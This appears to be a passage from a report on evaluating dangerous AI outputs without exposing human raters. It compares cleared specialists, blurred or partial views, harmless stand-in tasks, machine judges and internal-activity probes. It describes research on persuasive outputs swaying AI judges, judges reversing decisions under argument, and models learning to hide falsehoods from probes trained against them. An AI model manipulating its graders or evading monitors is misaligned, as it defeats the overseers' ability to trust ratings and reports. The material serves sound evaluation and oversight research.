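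The developer might instead assume that adding detail never makes a harmful answer less harmful. If raters mark the bare outline of an attack as harmful, the full version must then deserve a rating at least as low, and the developer can check the predictor's score against that limit without anyone reading the full version. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* notes that assumptions of this type can narrow the range of possible values even for cases nobody observes. The developer can test this assumption by looking for exceptions among rated outputs, but even if there are none, the developer still learns nothing about whether the attack would work.

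De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that when the experts or rules that select cases always make the same decision about some kind of case, that decision should be treated as the correct label. For a developer, this would mean assuming that whatever the filter always withholds is harmful. They tested the idea on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. Whether a child was later removed from home was known only for investigated cases. Where staff almost always decided against investigating, a model trained on the known outcomes also predicted low risk.

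This agreement is mildly reassuring, though the staff and the model could both miss the same things. In a partly artificial version of the data, a model trained only on known outcomes did badly on the calls that staff had confidently and correctly set aside, and testing it on investigated cases didn't reveal the problem.

Consistent experts can also be wrong. Doctors traditionally recommended a prostate biopsy only when a man's level of the protein PSA was above 4 nanograms per millilitre of blood. In one large trial, randomly selected men had a biopsy at the end even if their PSA was low. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, the results suggested that about 15% of men with a PSA below 4 and a normal physical examination had cancer.

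A developer can run the equivalent test by having a cleared specialist read a few randomly chosen withheld outputs. If the specialist reads 30 and agrees with the predictor about all of them, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate on withheld outputs is below 10%. In the example, this raises the lowest plausible share of harmful outputs caught from 15.8% to about 91%, but requires 30 exposures.

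The test is much weaker if most of the withheld outputs are false alarms. If only 2% are harmful, there is a 55% chance that a random 30 include no harmful ones, and the specialist will have learned only that the predictor recognises harmless biology. To see 30 harmful outputs, the specialist would have to read about 1,500. The other 1,470 would be safe to read, so the main drawback of the larger sample would be the time it takes.

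## What can replace a human reading of a dangerous output?

A developer can learn something about a dangerous output without sending it to ordinary raters. It can give the output to a few cleared specialists, show raters only part of it, test the same skill on harmless material, have a machine judge score it, or monitor the internal activity of the model that wrote it. With each successive option, people see less of the output, and the developer usually learns less about whether a technical answer is correct.

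### A few cleared specialists

Specialists with clearance read the whole output, so the developer still gets all the judgement an ordinary rating would provide. Clearance mainly protects against leaks. It does little to stop the output from persuading the specialists, and it reduces distress only because fewer people read the output.

In the strictest version, the developer takes the model to the specialists. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The drawback is that the developer doesn't learn the details.

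After a year of red-teaming, the agency shared some of what it had learned with Anthropic, as a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that permitted sharing, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier. A small group's reading thus produced rules that a machine can apply to any number of conversations. The rules identify worrying conversations, but they don't establish whether a weapon design would work.

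Specialists are also slow. At 20 minutes per transcript, one specialist would need about 50 eight-hour days to read the 1,197 transcripts that Anthropic's model flagged as high risk on its feedback platforms. Some specialists can instead review how a developer runs its tests. In a sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, six government biosecurity experts check the methods and the final risk category. This kind of review can reveal a badly designed test with little exposure to dangerous outputs, but it can't reveal a wrong score on a particular answer.

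With so few readers, one unusual opinion can strongly affect the result. Specialists can still agree closely if they score the same items. For *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 transcripts for how well a model's defences held and 50 responses for harm. Their agreement was 0.91 on the transcripts and 0.85 on the responses, where 1 is perfect. The chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed much more, perhaps because they judged scenarios they had developed themselves.

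### Showing only part of the output

The usual method for pictures is to blur them or remove the colour. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), crowd workers sorted images into sexual, graphic, safe or other. Different workers used six versions of the software, some of which let them reveal parts of a blurred image.

| How workers saw the images | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Said the work would leave them emotionally drained |
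|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 | 19% |
| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal a small area for good | −1.6 | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal a small area briefly | +0.4 | 18% |

A fixed blur made workers less accurate, but the changes in accuracy under the three adjustable designs could be due to chance. The hover design looks best because workers stayed accurate and far fewer expected the job to drain them. However, most of the images were easy to classify, and each worker saw only nine. A rater deciding whether a picture shows surgery or torture might have to reveal most of it.

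It is less clear whether blurring protects viewers. Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to view mostly disturbing images in their original form, in grey or with a fixed blur. The three groups didn't differ reliably in anxiety, mood or the number of intrusive memories they had during five minutes of reading. In a second experiment, 365 people chose the format themselves. Only 14% chose blur and 16% grey, and they fared no better than the rest.

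Viewers may have imagined what they couldn't see, since people in the blurred group reported putting a lot of effort into picturing the missing details. The experiments covered only immediate effects and didn't test the hover design, so Das and colleagues may still have found something useful. But their workers were predicting how a job would feel, which is weaker evidence than measurements of mood or memories. Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, recommend making such tools optional and warn that slow or clumsy ones can frustrate the moderators they are meant to protect. Developers have good reason to offer adjustable blur, but having it doesn't justify sending raters more gore.

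Software can soften text in a similar way. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people to moderate comments on an invented news site. One group saw the original comments. For the other three, the software hid which group of people a comment attacked, reworded the offensive phrases, or did both and let readers click to see the original words. All four groups judged about 75% to 80% of the comments correctly, and the two groups that saw reworded comments caught slightly more of the hate speech.

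Readers of the altered comments were no less tired or upset afterwards, although many said in interviews that the software had helped. They also rated the comments as less severe. The lower ratings hardly matter if a rater only has to say whether a comment breaks a rule, but a reward model trained on severity scores will learn to rate hate speech as milder than readers of the originals would. A developer could correct the scores only by having some raters read both versions.

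Hiding part of a technical answer protects against leaks better than splitting the answer among evaluators. If software removes the quantities and temperatures from a recipe for a toxin, a chemist can still check whether the stages come in a sensible order, but not whether the recipe would work. If the developer instead gives each of several chemists one complete step, they can check the quantities but not whether the steps fit together, and they could reassemble the recipe by comparing notes.

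A summary can remove a chatbot's persuasive argument and leave only the claim for the rater to check, but if another AI writes the summary, the rater may trust that AI instead. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to difficult questions on law, surgery and an invented language, then had them research the answers online. The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those were wrong. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4, which gave them no overall advantage. A summary should therefore describe the output without judging it.

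A description of the output's category, such as "detailed instructions for making a nerve agent", reveals the least. It is enough for evaluators to decide what the system should have done, but they must rely on the person or program that chose the category for every judgement about the text itself.

### A harmless task that needs the same skill

Developers can avoid producing the dangerous output by testing a harmless stand-in, such as the crop-protection exercise for Mythos 5.1, making a medicine, or growing low-risk bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a legal reason for doing so, since researchers who study AI help with weapons risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

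A stand-in can reduce all three hazards. Nobody learns how to make a weapon or has to look at gore, and if the developer invents the facts of a case, it knows the right answer however persuasively the system argues. Results on stand-ins help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they can't provide a rating of a particular dangerous output for training a reward model. A model that gives correct instructions for making a medicine nine times out of ten could still get a toxin recipe wrong.

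Two reasonable substitutes for a human reading can also produce different results. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI didn't help more novices complete the core steps of making a harmless virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding tasks at a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

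Both results can be true, because a novice can understand the protocol for making a virus and still contaminate the cells. But a developer that ran only the computer test would be much more worried than one that ran only the laboratory trial. Small details of a test can also affect its result. On one virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and novices with AI did no better than novices without AI. The researchers suspect that AI usually helps with such a task by finding the right paper.

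Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a more systematic way to choose stand-ins. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and check that results on the stand-in predict results on other similar, safe tasks before using it to draw any conclusions about the dangerous task.

Their suggested standard is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the other tasks. This would rule out useless stand-ins, but one that barely passes still leaves almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Going from safe tasks to the dangerous one also remains an extrapolation.

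### Machine judges

A machine judge scores an output against written rules, such as a point for each correct step in a laboratory protocol. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes several kinds of automatic marking. A program marks some biology tests by checking whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. For free-form answers, a jury of AI models judges whether they are correct, and a separate model judges whether the system refused.

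When only a model reads and grades an output, it can't distress a human reader, and nobody can photograph it on a screen. It could still leak, because the developer stores it and may send it to another company's model. The grading rules can also be hazardous, since an answer key for a weapons protocol is itself a weapons protocol. A specialist has to write the key, but only once, and the model can then use it to grade thousands of answers.

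On safe material, machine judges can match experts. *PRBench* (2025) had both decide whether answers to 101 professional tasks met a list of criteria. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two experts scored 0.59 with each other, GPT-4.1 scored 0.61 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.54 with them. A good judge was therefore about as useful as a second expert, although the experts often disagreed with each other.

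Machine judges seem less reliable on dangerous material. In *FUSE*, the experts agreed with each other on the overall verdicts for the defence transcripts (kappa 0.71) more than they agreed with the machine judge (0.52). The judge was too generous to the models, especially on the transcripts the experts considered least safe. On individual harmful responses, however, it came closest to the experts on the most harmful ones. A developer could therefore rely on this judge more to recognise a very harmful answer than to notice that a model's defences had failed badly.

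Persuasive wording also affects machine judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models score wrong solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5, with and without persuasive sentences that added nothing to the mathematics. The largest average increase was 8%, when GPT-3.5's average score on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Larger models weren't much harder to influence, and warning instructions helped only partly.

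A third of a point is a small change, and the original scores are more worrying. Before any persuasion, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 gave these wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5, depending on the judge and the problems. Some of that may be fair credit for a mostly sound method. Still, a developer that used such a judge to score toxin recipes would struggle to tell a working one from one with a fatal error. The small bias from persuasion matters more if the developer trains a system on the scores, since training can magnify it.

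AI judges can be much less stable when someone argues with them. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two replies in 100 pairs. The judges changed 1% of their decisions when asked the same question again, but 49% after a follow-up message with arguments for the reply they had rejected. The most effective type of message reversed 74% of decisions and cut the judges' agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%.

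That test shows a worst case, since every message argued against the judge's decision. When Dutta and Moharir chose which reply to argue for without regard to the first decision, the judges changed 19.4% of their decisions, and their agreement with people fell by at most about three percentage points. The judges moved towards the recommended reply no more than when they simply reconsidered. The messages seem to have made their decisions less consistent without giving the sender much control over them. Both judges are old models, and newer ones may change their decisions less often.

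A developer can avoid this problem by never letting the system reply to its judge. The developer can also reset the judge before each output, so that a false claim in one output can't affect the ratings of later ones. Human raters can't forget earlier outputs on request, so machine judges have an advantage here, even if a single persuasive output can still fool them.

### Monitors that read the model's activity

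A developer can also examine what happens inside a model while it writes. A language model is a network of simulated neurons, and each word it processes produces a pattern of activity, with one number per neuron. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the simplest kind of monitor, a linear probe, using an imaginary model with three neurons. Researchers give the model many texts about cats and average the activity, which comes to (0.8, 0, 0.35). This average defines a direction that represents cats.

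To check a new text, the probe multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number and adds the results. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) gives 0.56 + 0 + 0.105, or about 0.67, so the text probably concerns cats. Activity of (0.1, 0.9, 0) gives only 0.08. A real probe works on thousands of numbers and might detect text about nerve agents.

A probe that monitors a model's internal activity protects people from distress and leaks as well as a machine judge does, because nobody has to read the output. It may protect better against persuasion. A model arguing for a bad investment might internally represent its claim as false, and the probe could detect this however convincing the argument sounds. But if a developer trains the model to pass the probe's checks, the model may learn to produce the same falsehood with internal activity that the probe misses.

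Monitors are much worse at judging whether a technical answer is correct, because they measure what the model represents, not whether it is true. If a model has the wrong temperature for a reaction and shows no internal sign of doubt, a monitor can't detect the error.

The technique also has a mixed record. According to the same guide, in 2023 researchers made promising maps of which combinations of neurons stood for which concepts, but the concepts later turned out to be vaguer than they had thought. Attempts to use the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. In 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron signals he checked in one large model served one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this important work but doesn't think it means researchers will soon be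 able to explain these models fully.

Some of Anthropic's product monitors already rely on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, monitors are better used to select outputs for closer review than to replace that review.

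### How can anyone check the substitute?

A developer should trust a substitute only if its judgments match those of a careful person. The obvious way to check this for withheld outputs is to have a careful person read them, which the substitute was meant to avoid. Using a second machine judge to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check the second.

The same difficulty came up in an online exchange about work by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues on combining human and AI raters. A commenter suggested that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would say about its proposals, so the committee would never need to meet. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues asked in reply how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. They thought people must provide some of the evidence, but could provide less once the AI had proved reliable.

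The regress is a serious problem for machine judges and monitors, but less so for specialists, because they are careful people who read the output themselves. Despite the regress, developers can get some evidence without exposing someone to every kind of output. They have at least four other ways to do this, each with its own weakness.

A developer can test a substitute for human reading on similar outputs that people are allowed to read. Anthropic tested its nuclear classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts it had generated, and the government agency confirmed which ones were harmful. In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. On real conversations, it wrongly flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons that were only about news from the Middle East.

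The test was a poor guide to false alarms because it contained few harmless prompts. Anthropic reports that 96.2% of all labels were correct, which is possible only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 9% chance of labeling all 80 correctly.

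Anthropic found these errors because flagged news discussions are safe to read. It fixed some of them by having another system review several flagged conversations together. Missed weapons conversations are harder to find because nobody has a reason to look at them. Planting known examples helps, and the classifier caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. But planted examples resemble dangers that someone has thought of.

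The FUSE judge's errors changed with the severity of the material, which suggests that a developer should also check whether errors grow as safe outputs get closer to the dangerous ones. A good average on mild material would hide such an increase.

**Several judges.** *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents respond to cyberattacks, used AI judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found no sign that any of them noticeably favoured its own developer's models. A security expert also graded a random sample of the work without seeing the judges' scores. On 98% of the 60 checkpoints in the sample, the expert and the judges differed by at most one point.

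Agreement among AI judges is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of dangerous outputs. If their errors are unrelated, all three miss only 1 dangerous output in 1,000. But if half of each judge's misses are shared by all three, they all miss 50 in 1,000. Shared errors are plausible because developers train their models on much of the same text, and checking whether the judges agree can't detect these errors.

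Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. Dutta and Moharir found that follow-up messages reversed 75% of decisions on which the two judges had first disagreed, compared with 43% of those on which they had agreed. A developer can therefore send disputed outputs to a specialist, along with a few random outputs the judges agreed on, in case the judges were wrong.

One option is to show a small number of outputs to people who consent. For FUSE, three experts each scored 50 harmful responses, and those 150 exposures were enough to show how the judge's errors varied with severity. The experts didn't see the judge's scores, which matters because people tend to grow more confident in an answer they have already been given. Even a small random sample can rule out a very high error rate, as in the earlier example of a specialist reading 30 withheld outputs.

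A rater can consent to the risk of being left with a disturbing memory, but not on behalf of the people who might be killed if a weapon design leaked. Consent also doesn't make it legal for a rater to open an image of child abuse.

Sometimes nobody needs to judge an output because events will show whether it was right. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, and an attack on an isolated test computer either succeeds or fails. The forecasts of Armstrong's counterfactual oracle can also be checked this way, but a pathogen design can't, because nobody should make the pathogen to test it.

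Cryptography can help outsiders trust such results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove that a particular model achieved a stated score without revealing the model's inner workings or training data. The method still takes a lot of computation for large biological models. It also can't prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, and proving a score is of little use if the test is bad.

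### Choosing between the substitutes

The substitutes protect against different hazards, so the best choice depends on what makes the output dangerous and what the developer needs to know.

| Substitute | Misleading the evaluator | Leaking information | Distress | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared specialists | Little protection | Strong protection if the vetting is sound | Fewer people affected | Speed, and details the specialists can't share |
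| Partial view | Good if it removes the argument | Good if it removes the key details | Unproven | Judgements that depend on the hidden part |
| Harmless stand-in | Good if the right answer is known | Strong | Strong | A rating of the actual output |
| Machine judge | Prevents carry-over, but persuasion still has some effect | Strong, apart from stored copies and the answer key | Complete | Reliable judgement of new or subtle answers |
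| Internal monitor | Promising but unreliable | Strong, apart from stored copies | Complete | Whether what the model represents is true |

Suppose an automated red-teaming program gets a model to write a 12-step protocol for making a known toxin. One step gives an unfamiliar fix for a problem that usually ruins the batch. The developer wants to know whether to tighten the model's safeguards before release.

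A developer can begin with methods that don't expose anyone to the output. Suppose a monitor indicates that the model was representing a toxin, and a machine judge confirms that it didn't refuse. That is enough information if the developer would tighten the safeguards for any model that answers such a request, but not if its decision depends on whether the protocol in the output would work.

Three machine judges compare the model's protocol for making a toxin with a specialist's answer key. They all accept 11 of the steps but disagree about the model's fix for a production problem, and the key doesn't include that fix. The developer then asks the model to solve the same problem in the production of a harmless enzyme. A laboratory finds that seven of the model's ten suggestions work. The fix for the toxin protocol is therefore plausible, but a three-in-ten chance that it is wrong is large.

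A cleared biochemist now reads the disputed step with the toxin's name and the quantities removed, and concludes that the remedy is sound in principle but works only within a narrow range of concentrations. If that isn't enough to make the decision, someone has to see the quantities. It should be the same biochemist, who can record whether the protocol would work without writing down how to correct it.
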